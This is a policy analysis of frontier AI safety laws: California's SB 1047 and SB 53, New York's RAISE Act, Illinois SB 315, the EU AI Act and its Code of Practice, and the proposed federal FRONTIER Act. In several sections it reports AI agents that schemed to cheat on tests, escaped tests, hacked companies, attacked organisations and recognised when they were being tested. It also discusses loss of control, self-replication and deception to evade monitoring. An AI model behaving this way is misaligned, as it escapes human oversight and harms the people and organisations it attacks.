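OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic gave it cautious support after the amendments, and Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, wrote that California should probably pass it, according to Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024). Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the film and television actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported it. Employees of several leading AI companies also supported it, arguing that developers could reasonably test whether their models might cause severe harm, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). Wiener said the bill only required testing that the companies had already promised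 to do.

More than 130 start-up founders and the investor Y Combinator signed a letter against the bill, claiming that its vague language could "kill California tech", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz ran a loud public campaign against it. Several Democratic members of Congress from California also opposed it, including former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, who called it "well-intentioned but ill informed".

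In its *Floor Alert* (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce gave legislators the business case against the amended bill. It complained, among other things, that developers would be held responsible for what other people did with their models. The Chamber compared this to holding an engine maker responsible for any dangerous vehicle someone later built around the engine. The comparison exaggerates, because SB 1047 required reasonable care rather than a guarantee, and excluded harms to which a model had not materially contributed.

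The complaint is stronger for open models, which anyone can download and alter. Their developers cannot stop a user from removing the safeguards or training the model on data about weapons, and the bill would have held them responsible for versions that cost less than $10 million to modify. For a sufficiently capable model, reasonable care might have meant keeping it closed. Supporters of the bill could accept that result for a model that helps people make weapons, but it would have hurt the researchers and small companies that rely on open models.

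The Chamber also argued that nobody could know what reasonable care required against a speculative danger. It asked whether a developer could ever go ahead if it could not rule out misuse of its model. It objected to identifying dangerous models by computing power, since a cheaper and more efficient model could do the same damage. It predicted that customers would move to cloud providers abroad and that countries with looser rules would take the lead in AI.

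OpenAI mainly argued for federal rules instead of a patchwork of state laws. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the implications for national security called for federal regulation, according to The Decoder. Wiener replied that Congress had not acted and promised to support a strong federal law that replaced California's.

Each side also commissioned polls. *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten based on accounts from anonymous supporters, says the opponents' poll described the bill in loaded terms. It also reports that Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25% in a later poll, with wording agreed on by people from both sides.

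The state Senate had passed an early version by 32 votes to 1, but opposition grew even as amendments weakened the bill. The Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 to 16 on August 28, according to Tech Policy Press. When it returned to the Senate the next day, nine senators voted against it.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, but accepted much of the case for it in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024). He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the claim that the state had no role in regulating such risks.

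Governor Newsom's main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and would apply strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

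A compute threshold can miss a small but dangerous model. But *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* points out that hardly anyone in the debate had asked for stricter rules on small models. Many opponents had demanded guarantees that smaller developers would be exempt. Regulating high-risk uses would do little about an engineered pandemic, because a terrorist group that adapts a model to make a weapon will not follow California's rules on sensitive applications. The state can realistically regulate only the company that built the model.

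Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed a law that used the same threshold of 10^26 operations and reserved its main duties for companies with large revenues. The concern in his veto message about overlooking small models therefore seems unlikely to have decided the veto. *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* blames wealthy Silicon Valley allies to whom Newsom owed favours, but this is an inference from who lobbied and who had donated. The two bills differ most in how much they required of companies.

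### The three laws that followed

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that a group of researchers would propose new safeguards. The group included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047, according to Fortune (2024). Senator Scott Wiener then wrote SB 53, drawing on the group's report. His office described the bill as turning the companies' voluntary commitments into law.

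The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is a transparency law. Frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company tests for dangerous abilities, protects its models from theft and manages the risks of using them internally. When it releases a model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. Developers with less revenue only have to publish basic information and report serious incidents. A well-funded company with no product to sell would therefore be exempt from the main duties, however powerful its model.

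The law sets no minimum level of safety for any of the ten subjects. A company may write a weak framework, and may later weaken it further if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. A company that violates its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company required to have one.

SB 53 is well aimed at extreme risks in two respects. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control, if this could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, by default every three months. These summaries could give officials some warning of a dangerous model that never goes on sale.

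SB 53 has weaker rules on reporting incidents than SB 1047 did. Under SB 1047, a developer would have had to report the theft or escape of a model if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. SB 53 requires a report on a theft or a loss of control only if someone is hurt, although a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Legislators would want to know if a model had copied itself to outside computers, but nobody would have to tell the state as long as the model hurt and deceived nobody in the process.

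New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California adopted SB 53. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* describes it as mainly a transparency bill, but it also barred large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one.

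Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the condition that the legislature amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, replaced much of the text with language from California's law. They removed the ban on dangerous releases and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The original act had covered only models that cost more than $100 million in computing, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the amendments also removed this threshold.

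New York kept some stricter provisions. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That office may become the most important part of the law, since it can add detail without waiting for the legislature. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

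Illinois went further with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. The bill had sponsors from both parties and passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). It resembles the other two laws but also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor for yearly audits, starting in 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

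The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars auditors from having a financial stake in the developer and bars the developer from tying their pay to the result. Auditors may see the unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Auditors check whether the developer did what the law and its own framework required. They do not have to judge whether its models are safe, so a developer with a weak framework could pass every audit.

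| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, final) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing | 10^26 operations; main duties above $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Same as California |
| Main duties | Reasonable care, safety protocol, shutdown capability, annual audit | Publish and follow a safety framework | Publish and follow a safety framework | Publish and follow a safety framework, annual audit from 2028 |
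| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Power to stop a model | Ban on releases with unreasonable risk; injunctions | None | No ban on dangerous releases | No ban on dangerous releases, but companies must file a disclosure statement to operate |

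The information on the Illinois penalties comes from a summary by Carahsoft, a software vendor. The state's disclosure statement is a form of registration, in which officials receive information and a fee but do not decide whether a model is safe enough.

One advantage of the laws' similarity is that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers offer the same models nationwide, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Congress could still override that standard.

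### The sponsors ask for more

On September 3, 2026, the five legislators who had led the work on these laws published *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They cited reports that AI agents had schemed to cheat on tests, hacked real companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software, and they called this behaviour a warning shot.

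The legislators asked all frontier developers to set up a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework immediately. The companies would negotiate it together, and outsiders would be able to verify their compliance. The aim was to hold back the race for more capable systems until progress on safety had clearly overtaken it. The legislators considered such coordinated pacing measures "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing such a catastrophe".

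In the statement, the legislators conceded that their own laws were limited. They described them as the strongest of their kind in the country "(so far)", but none of the three can slow AI development, and two had not yet taken effect. The legislators still wanted the states, Congress and other countries to act. But they expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond, so they asked the companies to do voluntarily what no state had required.

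### Whether weak rules reduce the risk

Even someone who thinks only a global ban on superintelligence would be enough has reasons to want laws like these. The laws could directly reduce the risk a little, since a company required to test its models might find a serious problem it would otherwise have missed. The chance of this is small for the most dangerous systems, which could probably pass the tests.

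The indirect effects may matter more. Published test results, incident reports and protected whistleblowers make it more likely that the public hears about alarming behaviour, which could lead to stricter rules. A government that later wants to limit development also has to know which companies are capable of it, and these laws start to provide that information. But incident reports help only if an incident happens early enough to act on and someone notices it.

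Requiring safety frameworks probably changes less than the other measures, because most leading companies had already published one. Requiring companies to follow their frameworks could even backfire, since their lawyers might advise them to promise as little as possible.

Campaigning for mild laws also takes time and money away from campaigning for stricter ones. Endorsing a mild bill takes little of either, and it does no harm if no stricter bill is competing with it. No stricter bill was competing with SB 53 in California in 2025, but in New York its text replaced parts of a stricter bill that the legislature had already passed.

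### Whether weak rules lead to strong ones

Supporters of mild laws often hope that they will make stricter ones easier to pass. Psychologists have studied a similar idea in individuals, the foot-in-the-door effect, in which people who agree to a small request become more willing to agree to a larger one. *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research* (Beaman et al., 1983) pooled the experiments and found mixed results, including some in the opposite direction. Even a reliable effect in individuals would be weak evidence about legislatures, where members change and lobbyists respond to every bill.

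The opposite worry is that a mild law reduces support for further regulation. Politicians can claim to have dealt with the problem, and companies can argue against new rules until the effects of the existing ones are known. Past cases can be read as supporting either view. In 1965 Congress required a mild health warning on cigarette packets and barred states from requiring a different one, which suited the tobacco companies. Five years later it banned cigarette advertising on radio and television.

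The order in which the AI laws passed somewhat supports the hopeful view. California first required companies to publish their plans, New York then shortened the deadline for reporting incidents and created an office to write rules, and Illinois later added audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from transparency to verification. Independent checks on compliance are easier to argue for once companies have made commitments in writing.

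The same laws also support the pessimists' view. SB 53 gave Hochul a milder text with which to replace much of New York's bill, so it partly limited how strict New York's law became. The audits in Illinois only restore something that SB 1047 would have started two years earlier, and the auditors will check compliance with a less demanding law. AI also improved greatly between 2024 and 2026 and the public became more worried, so Illinois might have required audits even if SB 53 had never passed.

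Three laws in three states are too few to settle the question. A better test would be whether California adopts a stricter law after its experience with SB 53. SB 53 requires officials to recommend updates to its definitions every year from 2027, so legislators will have a regular chance to reconsider at least its scope.

### Two lessons from SB 1047

Some campaigners concluded from the veto that moderation doesn't work. Calvin says SB 1047 was light-touch from the start, and Wiener softened it further at the companies' request. The Chamber of Commerce still told legislators that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix the bill. If companies will fight a moderate bill as hard as a strict one, advocates lose little by asking for what they want. A demand for a pause might also make a bill like SB 1047 look like a compromise.

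Others concluded that the bill had not been moderate enough. Dean Ball, a policy writer who criticised SB 1047, suggested after the veto that supporters split it into smaller bills and pursue audits, whistleblower protections or transparency requirements one at a time. That is close to what happened, with SB 53 covering transparency and whistleblower protections and Illinois later adopting audits with no votes against in its House. The next bill to become law in California was much milder than SB 1047, although some of SB 1047's supporters had warned the companies to expect a much harsher one.

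The 2024 concessions won Anthropic's cautious support. They did not need to win over many more legislators, because the bill passed both houses comfortably. It failed only because the governor vetoed it, and a different governor might have signed it.

Both lessons fit the facts because they are about different provisions. Further moderation has produced laws on publishing plans, reporting incidents and hiring auditors, but no power to keep a dangerous model off the market, the part of SB 1047 that would have mattered most for extinction risk. Legislators in California and New York voted to ban dangerous releases, but Governor Newsom vetoed California's bill and Governor Hochul had the ban removed from New York's.

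## The European Union's rules for the most capable models

The European Union (EU) has a stricter law than any American state. Its AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, fine developers and demand that they take a model off the European market. Most of the Act concerns particular uses of AI, such as border control and hiring. One chapter covers general-purpose models and sets extra duties for those with "systemic risk", which in practice means frontier models.

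### Which models the chapter covers

A model legally has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". *Article 51* in the European Commission's edition of the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them, a tenth of the figure in the American state laws. The Commission can also designate a smaller model that is equally capable or influential. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the developer of a model above the threshold may contest the label, but must show from the model's abilities that it poses no systemic risk.

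Developers must notify the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that companies allocate computing power well before training, so they should know in advance whether a model will cross it. Officials can therefore learn of a powerful model before it is finished.

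Developers of these models have four main duties. They must test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the models against theft and attack.

*Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the legal definition of systemic risk, which includes large-scale harm to public health, safety or society as a whole but does not mention extinction. The Act's preamble, which guides interpretation but creates no duties, mentions loss of control and models that copy themselves or train other models. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) cites the passage on loss of control and lists "unintended issues of control over autonomous general-purpose AI models" alongside chemical and biological weapons.

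### The 2023 negotiations

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT's release, and its draft had no chapter on general-purpose models. The European Parliament added duties for all "foundation models" in June 2023. Parliament then had to agree on a text with the member states' governments.

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules on the models themselves, and the talks stalled. In a joint paper reported by Reuters, the three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no penalties at first. They wanted to regulate the uses of AI, not the underlying technology. France and Germany also wanted to protect their start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which lobbied against the rules. The three countries have about 47% of the EU's population, so they needed only one more government to block the whole Act.

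Parliament's negotiators refused to give up binding rules, and the two sides reached a deal in December. It kept the duties to test models and reduce risks, but only for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The Commission thought at the time that this covered OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, so the European start-ups avoided these duties. Developers of other general-purpose models only had to document them, adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training data, and developers of open models were excused from much of the documentation. Governments also got a code of practice, but as a way to meet legal duties, not replace them. In the same talks, governments won exceptions for police use of live facial recognition, which Parliament had wanted to ban.

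Timing helped the chapter survive. Legislators were already well into work on an AI bill when ChatGPT made the subject urgent, so they could add to that bill instead of starting a new one. The three governments could not easily block the chapter without endangering a law they otherwise supported.

### The Code of Practice

The Act does not say which tests are good enough or how much risk is too much. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, wrote a Code of Practice to fill in the details, and the Commission published it in July 2025. The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

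Companies that sign this chapter must examine four dangers for every such model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists deception, self-replication and the autonomous improvement of AI among the possible causes.

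The company first defines levels of risk, usually by what a model can do, and decides which levels it will accept. It then tests the model, normally with outside evaluators as well as its own staff, and allows a margin for error. It may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. It must explain this judgement in a report to the AI Office.

Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach and ten for a death. If a model copies itself out of the company's computers, that counts as a breach even if nobody gets hurt. California's law would usually not require a report in that case.

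OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the other parts harmful to innovation. Meta did not sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The large Chinese developers were not on the first list of signatories either.

Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply, while other companies must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", according to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, which the Commission must assess individually. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. For the risks that matter most here, xAI is therefore in the same position as OpenAI, while Meta has to show compliance by other means.

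This arrangement limits how strict the Code can be. A low ceiling on acceptable risk might have led more companies to refuse to sign, as Meta did. Under the Code, each developer sets its own ceiling, so two companies with similar models could accept quite different chances of disaster and both comply. The AI Office can challenge a company's reasoning, but it has no official numerical limit to hold the company to.

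### What the simplification package changed

In July 2025 more than 40 heads of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to delay the Act by two years. They wanted the delay to cover the duties for general-purpose models too. The Commission refused, and those duties took effect in August. But in November it proposed the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that became law in 2026.

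The package mainly delayed the rules for high-risk uses. Rules for sensitive areas such as employment and law enforcement were due in August 2026 and will now apply from December 2, 2027. Rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, moved to August 2, 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Companies with generative AI already on the market got four extra months to add machine-readable marks to its output, as 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* ("EU AI regulation enters the phase of substantive enforcement"). The package also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

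The chapter on models with systemic risk kept its timetable. The 10^25 presumption, the power to withdraw a model and the size of the fines have not changed since 2024. The Commission said it delayed the rules for high-risk uses because technical standards were lacking, whereas the model rules already had the Code. Keeping the model rules on schedule was probably also easier politically, because they burden only a few companies, most of them American, while the high-risk rules burden thousands of European businesses.

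### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties took effect. It can now demand documents and access to a model for its own tests. Under Article 93 of the Act, it can also ask a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. These are formally requests, but the Commission can fine a company that ignores one.

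*Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in annual sales could be fined up to $1.5 billion, compared with at most $3 million per violation under the American state laws. The Commission can fine a company for negligence before anyone has been harmed. It must hear the company before imposing a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the amount.

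In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" and reserves its new enforcement powers for cases where discussions are not enough. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with additional questions for developers of systemic-risk models. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reported that about 30 companies received the requests.

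By then AI agents had broken out of tests at several companies. One from OpenAI had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and a Claude model from Anthropic had attacked three organisations. On September 11 a Commission spokesman said that companies should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* ("EU threatens AI providers with model recall") that the Commission had never before publicly raised the possibility of a recall in connection with specific incidents.

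OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, citing Euronews. In early December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had only requested information and was still assessing the answers, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission had not announced any fine or recall under this chapter.

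A case about reporting may be easier. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report after its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). A missing report is much easier to prove than a poor risk assessment, and it raises fewer questions about what good safety practice is.

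### Whether the Act covers models before release

The summer's incidents happened during tests, which the Act may not cover. It excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* interprets this as excluding models that companies use only for such work. Several lawyers have made the same point about the two companies. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around the moment something goes on sale.

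The Commission reads the law more broadly and says the duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. The text gives this reading some support, because the duty to reduce systemic risks includes risks from a model's development. If a company later sells the model in Europe, officials can reasonably ask how it managed the risks during training. The case is harder if the model never goes on sale.

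A company might keep its best model in-house and use it only to develop the next one. The European Commission's *General FAQ* extends the rules to internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that writes the code for a company's next product might therefore be covered. But the company could argue that this use is research, and no court has decided the question. If the greatest danger comes from recursive self-improvement inside a laboratory, much of the Act's value for preventing extinction depends on whether the rules cover this use.

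### Reach, updates and staff

The power to withdraw a model is stronger than anything in the state laws, but it covers only the European market. A company could comply with a recall and keep running the same model in California. A recall also cannot delete copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

The chapter applies to companies in the EU market wherever they have their headquarters. It has no revenue threshold, so a well-funded start-up is not exempt for lack of sales. The Act excludes military uses. Many foreign developers will accept the rules rather than give up European customers, which gives the EU some influence over their conduct elsewhere. If the EU required something as costly as a halt to development, they might leave the market instead, which would not make their models safer.

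The rules are easier to update than most. The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without a new law, unless Parliament or the member states object, and experts can revise the Code. These changes could strengthen or weaken the rules. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more companies, and a future Commission could raise it to spare them or because European industry wants weaker rules.

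Enforcement also depends on a small staff. The AI Office employs more than 140 people, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure for the unit that evaluates models. A panel of 60 outside experts advises them and held a special meeting on October 9 about loss-of-control incidents and recursive self-improvement, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Forty people might be enough to read the safety reports of a dozen frontier developers, but they would struggle to repeat the tests themselves, especially on models that can recognise when they are being tested. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the office needs more resources, technical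 expertise and political backing.

### The competitiveness objection

Critics say Europe is regulating an industry it barely has. Days after the deal in 2023, President Emmanuel Macron of France complained that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented. Meta argued that the Code would slow the release of frontier models in Europe and hurt the European companies that build on them. The lawyers and evaluators needed to meet the same duty also cost a start-up in Paris a larger share of its budget than they cost Google.

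Supporters reply that American companies must meet the same duties to sell in Europe, so the rules do not favour them there. In its FAQ on the Act, the European Commission also argues that without an EU-wide law each country might write its own, and that people and businesses are slower to adopt AI they do not trust. When it drafted the Act, the Commission estimated that about 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

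The objection is more persuasive against the Act as a whole than against this chapter. Most European companies do not train models with 10^25 operations, and several of the companies that do had already promised similar safety work. Europe's shortage of frontier developers has older causes, including less venture capital and computing power than in the United States. Delayed access to new models is a more plausible harm, because it affects every business that uses AI. Meta withheld some models from Europe in 2024, before the systemic-risk duties applied, and blamed uncertainty about European regulation, mainly over the use of personal data.

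## The FRONTIER Act and the trade of state laws for federal rules

Congress has not passed a law on extreme risks from AI. AI companies want Congress to preempt state laws, and many advocates of strict rules want a federal power to stop dangerous models, something no state can fully do. Preemption has therefore become a bargaining chip. A deal could produce a federal law stronger than any state's, or a weak law that also stops states from passing stronger ones.

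### Attempts to cancel state laws without replacing them

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of President Trump's budget bill. The ban came with no federal safety rules. Dario Amodei of Anthropic opposed it in *The New York Times* and asked Congress to write transparency rules instead, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. Seventeen Republican governors also objected. A last-minute compromise would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted child-safety laws, but it collapsed. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban from the bill.

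Opposition to preemption was less complete than the vote suggests. Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the push for the ban, voted to remove it once the compromise had failed. That autumn, Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill, but this also failed.

In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It required the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, and states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome could lose some federal broadband money. But an executive order cannot cancel a state law. Supporters of preemption still needed Congress to pass a law, which would take some Democratic votes because of the Senate's 60-vote rule.

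### The Great American AI Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that would preempt state laws, according to a commentary by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). He eventually persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her.

They and four colleagues published a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, on June 4, 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use them. In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks, and federally licensed organisations would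 have audited them. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, but the text did not distinguish this from preempting them. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also concluded that the draft could preempt all three laws.

People from both parties objected to the preemption. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

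An opposing group, the Tech Oversight Project, also surveyed the two sponsors' districts. Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward* reports that 56% of Obernolte's constituents and 63% of Trahan's opposed their efforts to "weaken" state AI laws. That wording probably inflated the numbers, since few people favour weakening a safety law.

### Whom the FRONTIER Act would cover

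On July 23 the same six members introduced the frontier-model part of the draft as a separate bill (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has three tiers, and each adds to the duties of the one before.

| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over the past three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum, but it must have begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report safety incidents |
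| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a yearly auditor; register; report on risks from internal use |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Hire a licensed evaluator to judge whether its safety measures are adequate |

The revenue minimum for large developers is much lower than California's $500 million a year, so the bill would cover some companies that spend heavily but earn little. A laboratory that sold almost nothing would still fall outside the two upper tiers.

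Under the state laws, a company can comply by following a weak framework it wrote itself. FRONTIER would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security set minimum requirements for frameworks and revise them every year. Penalties could reach $1 million per day for each violation, so a year-long violation could cost $365 million.

The bill would also close a gap in California's incident reporting. All frontier developers would have to report the theft of a model or a loss of control within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt.

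### Licensed evaluators and the standard they would apply

The evaluators, which the bill calls independent verification organisations, would need a federal licence. To get one, they would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and explain how they would test a developer's safety measures. They would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. Officials would have to revoke an evaluator's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the evaluator had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

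Developers would choose and pay their own evaluators, which would give evaluators a reason to be lenient. Credit-rating agencies had the same incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own mortgage securities. The threat of losing their licence should make evaluators less lenient. But people harmed by a model could sue its evaluator only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Without some protection from lawsuits, few organisations would take the job, because one missed danger could bankrupt them.

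Evaluators would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. This cost-benefit test could be very strict. At the official US value of a life, the deaths of all Americans would count as a loss of about $4,800 trillion. A model expected to bring $1 trillion in benefits would fail if it had more than a 1-in-4,800 chance of causing those deaths.

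In practice, the result would depend on the evaluator's estimate of that chance. An evaluator who thought extinction too speculative to count as a "foreseeable and material" risk could leave it out, and developers would have good reason to hire such an evaluator.

After a bad assessment, the developer would have to explain how it planned to respond, and the evaluator would say whether the plan was good enough. The assessment would not automatically block the model. The bill leaves it to later regulations to specify when a developer must make changes.

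The assessments would also start late. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have up to a year to hire an evaluator after the first suitable one got its licence. If everyone used the full time, the two steps would take at least 18 months. At the rate METR measured in November, the time horizons of the best models would grow about thirtyfold in that time.

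### What the government could do about a dangerous model

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident would have to involve a weapon, a serious crime or cyberattack by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

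The Secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, without warning if there was no time for one. The developer could demand a hearing within the department, but courts could block the order at this stage only on constitutional grounds. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding of danger. Courts could overturn a final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and people who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

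This power is much stronger than any in the state laws, and it would apply before a model went on sale. Its main weakness is that the danger must be imminent. A company whose models design better models every few months could be creating a serious risk of losing control without any particular disaster being imminent. Officials might also struggle to justify a new order every 90 days if the risk took years to resolve.

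The orders would become the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The administration could no longer improvise with other laws, as it did in June when it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. But it could still use those laws for other reasons, such as the risk that a foreign government would steal the model.

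The Under Secretary could raise the bill's computing and financial thresholds but not lower them. If a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations turned out to be dangerous, only Congress could extend the law to cover it.

### Which state laws it would cancel

States could no longer impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and evaluations, and incident reporting. This limit appears to cover existing laws despite the word "new", because the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI, set rules for their own agencies and enforce general laws such as those on negligence. State attorneys general could sue developers for violating the federal law's reporting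 and evaluation rules.

This preemption is narrower than the June draft's, but it would be permanent. It might not cover a plain ban on releasing dangerous models, such as the one Newsom vetoed, because such a ban is not a rule about disclosure, audits or reporting. But a state could not require developers to get approval before release, and courts would have to decide whether a particular ban amounts to such a requirement.

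The bill sets no separate date for preemption, so the state laws would lose force as soon as the president signed it. Developers would then have up to a year to publish their federal frameworks, and the government would have six months to open its incident reporting system. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state rule in force until its federal replacement took effect.

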